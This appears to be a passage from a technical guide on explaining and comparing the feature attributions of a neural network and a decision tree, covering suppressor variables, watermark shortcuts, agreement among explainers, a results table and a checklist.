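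Crediting x2 therefore seems correct if the question is what the network uses, but misleading if readers take it to mean that x2 is associated with the label. Haufe and colleagues are right that many readers do this. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise glucose, so for a given reading, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. The Shapley values for carbohydrates are negative at high intakes. Using carbohydrate intake this way helps the prediction, but it doesn't mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

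The distinction also matters in audits. Suppose x1 is a test score that is biased for or against a group, the signal is ability, and x2 records group membership. The network uses x2 to remove the bias and gives a positive answer to half of each group. The one-split tree never receives x2, and it gives a positive answer to half of one group and to nobody in the other. An auditor who sees that the network relies on x2 and orders the column removed could introduce the disparity they want to prevent.

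Two recent methods aim to give suppressors no credit. One, by Martin and Haufe, modifies Shapley values so that the inputs already known are set by intervention instead of observed. If someone sets a patient's glucose to a fixed value, that value no longer reveals anything about diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit. The method requires knowing which variables cause which. Scoring each input on its own would be simpler, but Martin and Haufe point out that it misses inputs that matter only together. The two coin tosses show this, but Martin and Haufe's own example, the product of two inputs that are 0 or 1, does not, because each input is informative alone.

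*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method that needs training data but no causal knowledge. It takes a local linear explanation, such as LIME's, and replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the linear model's output in nearby cases, divided by the output's variance. For the score x1 − x2, this gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In tests on images with planted shapes and correlated background noise, PatternLocal generally assigned less importance to the background than other attribution methods did. But when the shapes could move and rotate, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better.

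PatternLocal is less suitable for finding which inputs a network uses. On the test classifier's data, a network with the score 2·x1 ignores x2, but both inputs have the same covariance with the score, so PatternLocal's formula gives each of them 0.5 when applied to all the data. The correction that removes false credit for suppressors therefore gives false credit to unused copies of other inputs, such as x2.

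### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Two models trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut. For example, a hospital's neural network and decision tree might both rank a scanner's serial number as the most important input because one scanner is used for the sickest patients. Their agreement confirms that the serial number predicts the label at this hospital, but not that it will elsewhere.

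In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) created such a shortcut by adding a translucent watermark to 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. They measured the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph. For networks trained on the watermarked images, this was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with equally common watermarks scored 0.89 on both tests. Testing the models on data where the suspected shortcut no longer works can therefore reveal a problem that comparing their rankings cannot.

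The same experiment shows how explainers can agree because they share a bias. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to networks trained with the informative watermark, with the uninformative one and with none. All five methods highlighted the watermark for every network. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variance in the importance assigned to the marked area, but whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

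Some of the credit given to the watermark may be correct. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on images with the informative watermark, so the watermark affected their output. But the attributions were a poor way to tell which networks had learned the shortcut, and agreement among five methods did not make them better evidence.

Something similar can happen with tabular data. If an applicant's income is ten standard deviations above average, an explainer will rank that applicant's income near the top for almost any model that uses income, because attributions usually grow with distance from the baseline. A useful control is to apply the same explainer to an untrained network. If the tree's ranking agrees as closely with the untrained network's ranking as with the trained network's, the agreement is not evidence of what the network learned.

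Agreement between closely related explainers is also weak evidence, because algorithms that estimate the same quantity don't confirm each other independently. Ayad and colleagues found that three versions of SHAP gave very similar results on trees, but that these results were the furthest from the ground truth. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because the ground truth assigns each input one fixed importance, while SHAP values vary from case to case.

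### All the results for the test classifier

The table lists the earlier results for the test classifier. Attributions are for the case (1, 1, 1), and losses are in percentage points of accuracy. The three numbers refer to x1, x2 and x3.

| Method | Network | Tree | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input times gradient | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | The tree's score is flat except at its threshold |
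| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1, 1, 0 | does not apply | The tree's score jumps |
| Marginal SHAP | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Only the network responds to x2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | The network's scores are twice as large |
| Impurity importance | does not apply | 1, 0, 0 | Only trees have splits |
| Loss when set to the mean | 0, 0, 0 | 50, 0, 0 | The network's other input still gives the right sign |
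| Loss when shuffled | 25, 25, 0 | 50, 0, 0 | The network gets half of the conflicting cases right |
| Loss when shuffled given the other inputs | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Loss after retraining without the input | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Loss when x1 and x2 are shuffled together | 50 | 50 | None |
| Probe accuracy on the hidden layer | 100%, 100%, 100% | does not apply | The tree has no hidden layer |
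| Loss after removing the probed direction | 50, 50, 0 | does not apply | The tree has no hidden layer |
| Weights after exact conversion, on real cases | 1, 1, 0 | does not apply | The tree needs no conversion |
| Inputs in a surrogate trained on real cases | x1 or x2 | does not apply | The tree needs no surrogate |
| Inputs in a surrogate trained on independently drawn inputs | x1 and x2 | does not apply | The tree needs no surrogate |

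Most of the differences arise because x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. Methods that change x2 alone can show that the network uses it and the tree doesn't, although mean replacement shows this only in the score, not in accuracy. Conditional shuffling and retraining don't distinguish the two models. Only the probe finds x3, which reaches the hidden layer but not the score.

An analyst who only retrained the models would report perfect agreement, while one who only used marginal SHAP would report a disagreement about x2. Both would be correct, because the two methods measure different things.

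### A checklist for comparing a network with a tree

1. Fix the question before computing anything. To find out what this network uses, change its inputs separately or use marginal SHAP. To find out what the data contain, use conditional measures or retraining. Decide in advance whether a suppressor should count as important.
2. Use one explainer and one output for both models, with the same cases and background data. If both produce log-odds, explain the log-odds. Add up the columns that encode one variable, and compare each input's share of the total, since the models' scores may have different scales.
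3. Group correlated inputs and compare the groups first. If the groups agree and only their members differ, the models may be using interchangeable copies.
4. Retrain each kind of model at least ten times, with new seeds and resampled data, to learn the normal spread. If the network agrees with the tree about as well as with other networks, the remaining disagreement needs no special explanation. Include an untrained network as a control.
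5. Confirm the main findings by ablation in each model. Shuffle the inputs or groups on which the rankings differ, and record the change in the score as well as in accuracy. If an input ranks highly but shuffling it never changes the score, the ranking is wrong about what the model uses.
6. Try cases on which the two accounts predict different outputs. For the test classifier, the network's attributions imply that changing x2 from +1 to −1 lowers the score, while the tree's imply that nothing happens. Entering x1 = +1 and x2 = −1 gives "negative" from the network and "positive" from the tree, so each account is right about its own model. With real data, look first for actual cases in which two usually correlated inputs differ, because they test the models without creating impossible inputs.
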